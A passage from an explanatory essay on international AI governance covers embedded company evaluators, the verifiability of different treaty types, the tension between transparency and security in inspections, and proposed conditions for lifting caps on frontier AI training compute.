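Two of the companies have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded third-party evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match that commitment, according to the Indian news agency ANI.

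Evaluators who work inside a company learn which records it keeps, which of them matter and whom to ask about them. Treaty inspectors would need the same knowledge, and few people outside the companies have it. But a company can admit evaluators without promising to act on what they find, and it can usually withdraw the invitation. The evaluators' independence would be more credible if they had published something the company wanted to keep quiet. For an international agreement, the most useful effect would be a Chinese developer admitting evaluators on similar terms, because Beijing has little reason to rely on assurances from Americans chosen by an American company.

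Auditors and evaluators do most of their work in confidence, so outsiders can judge the promises sooner than the results. The companies could help by publishing how many problems the evaluators raised and what happened to each, even if they kept the technical details secret.

### What inspectors can check and what states will let them see

Harack and colleagues assessed several kinds of AI agreement under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers could split training across many small data centres with little loss, that methods would improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover. The table gives their rough verdicts.

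| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
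| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

This is probably the best practical argument for starting with weak agreements. Governments could already verify several agreements that create contacts and joint institutions, while limits on data centres would have to wait for new verification equipment.

The verdicts are less encouraging about what Trump and Xi discussed. Their understanding on military AI belongs in the bottom row. The incident channel is close to the row on emergencies, though governments can send voluntary alerts without any verification. Without it, they couldn't tell whether a month without alerts meant that nothing had gone wrong or that the other side had not reported an accident.

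Five years may also be too long. If fully self-improving AI arrives within one to two years, as the LessWrong writer forecasts, inspectors would get their equipment too late, which is the risk Scher and colleagues want to avoid.

States would install special-purpose hardware in each data centre to help verify what its chips were doing. They would also build a separate data centre whose machines and software both sides had checked. The separate data centre could test whether a computation broke the rules and report the result without showing either side the other's code or data.

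That second part exists mostly for political reasons. Harack and colleagues call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman had made the general argument in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Inspections must reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but what they reveal may help a rival to attack or overtake it. A deal is possible only if:

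access needed to prove compliance ≤ access the inspected state can safely allow

If the first is greater, two states may fail to agree even though both would be better off with fewer weapons. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in the arms competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War. If it was sincere, Iran's objection to wartime inspections in 2026 would be a later example.

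AI agreements face a similar problem. To confirm that nobody used a data centre for a forbidden training run, an inspector might have to see how the owner trains permitted models. A rival could use that information to catch up, or use a plan of the building to sabotage it.

Better technology can make verification easier by proving compliance with less access, or by making the same access reveal fewer secrets. Relations between the two governments matter just as much. A suspicious government demands more proof, and one that expects an attack allows less access, so a verification device good enough for Britain and France might be useless between the United States and China. A few years of inspections without a leak might persuade both governments to allow more access, though one leak might end the arrangement.

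Gan's model of a pause includes only the resources spent on inspections and leaves out this loss of security. If letting inspectors in also lowered each country's payoff by 0.5 in the model's units, a third of what it gains from compliance, both countries would prefer the agreement for about 6 months instead of 18.9. The 0.5 is arbitrary, but the fear of exposure could clearly decide whether a pause lasts.

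### When should the limits end?

Most people who propose limits on AI expect governments to lift them eventually, but have said little about when. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes lifting a halt once humanity has "justified confidence" that further development won't cause a catastrophe. Few people would disagree with that standard, but it would be hard to apply.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumed that China and the members of NATO had signed an agreement capping training compute, and asked what should allow them to raise the cap. None of the earlier weapons, climate and ozone treaties he surveyed set conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set dates or explained how a dissatisfied state could leave.

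He judged possible conditions by four criteria and gave accuracy the most weight. An accurate condition holds only when the risks really are under control, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it. The other criteria, in order of weight, were how much freedom the condition leaves each state, whether it can be verified beyond doubt, and whether earlier agreements have used it successfully.

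| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | States' freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in preparing for AI's risks | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
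| An organisation sets the terms later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Only progress in preparation scores high on accuracy, and nobody knows how to measure it well. Finke describes a test of whether an AI system would resist misuse. Testers with a strong incentive to succeed spent 3,000 hours attacking the system, and none could make it produce harmful output in all ten of the test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Governments that had relied on the first test would have lifted their limits too soon.

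A low number of incidents is easier to check, but Finke warns that someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose. Hiding incidents may be a more common problem. If each reported accident delayed the end of the limits, a government or company that wanted them lifted would have a reason not to report its accidents. This condition would therefore undermine the habit of disclosure that an incident channel is meant to create.

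Finke concludes that the agreement should end after five years and that the signatories should use the time to set up a new organisation. The organisation would propose conditions covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the signatories would have to accept them. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could also leave after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre had taken. Finke reasons that if a country outside the agreement began building one, members should have time to stay ahead of it.

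He would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up, and cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty in support. That treaty is a poor example because, after a minimum period, any party could end it with two years' notice and without giving a reason, as Japan did.

### An organisation without a standard

Finke left two grades blank for his preferred condition because they depend on what the organisation eventually proposes. The signatories could put off deciding how safe AI must become, but they would have to decide who appoints the organisation's staff, what information companies must give it, how its members vote and what happens if they disagree.

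Postponing the question can work, as it did in Finke's model, the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Its members promised research before they had agreed on any cuts in harmful chemicals, and two years later they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts. But atmospheric scientists could measure ozone, so the negotiators could argue from the same figures. An AI organisation would have to develop its measurements while governments and companies with a lot at stake tried to influence them.

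Finke expects companies to work hard to meet any condition, whatever its purpose, and others to try to keep the limits even if AI becomes safe. If the treaty contains no standard, both groups will try to influence the people who write one. The organisation would also need specialists, many of whom would have worked for the companies or hope to do so again. The IAEA has to resist political pressure too, but if it overlooked 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, it would be ignoring a published figure. An AI organisation with no published standard could give in to pressure without outsiders being able to tell.

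Finke's main protection is that the signatories must approve the conditions, which should prevent one group from getting whatever it wants but also makes deadlock more likely. Under his plan, an extension also needs agreement, so a country that wants the limits to end can reject every proposal and wait. If the limits instead stayed in force until everyone agreed to remove them, a country that benefited from them could block their removal. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of signatories could decide, but the United States and China, the two most likely to disagree, would both insist on belonging to it.

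Under the JCPOA, one stage of sanctions relief was due after eight years, or earlier if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The inspectors could therefore bring the date forward but not delay it. An AI agreement could instead keep its limits for a minimum period and lift them only after a favourable finding. That would be safer if the organisation making the finding were honest and competent. Governments would find it harder to accept, because they would be giving a body that doesn't yet exist the power to keep the limits in place indefinitely.

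Deadlock wouldn't keep things as they were, either, because a fixed cap weakens as methods improve. Even at the low estimate of a threefold improvement each year, the cap would be 243 times too high after five years. The organisation would have to lower it, or persuade the signatories to do so, while still deciding when to raise it.
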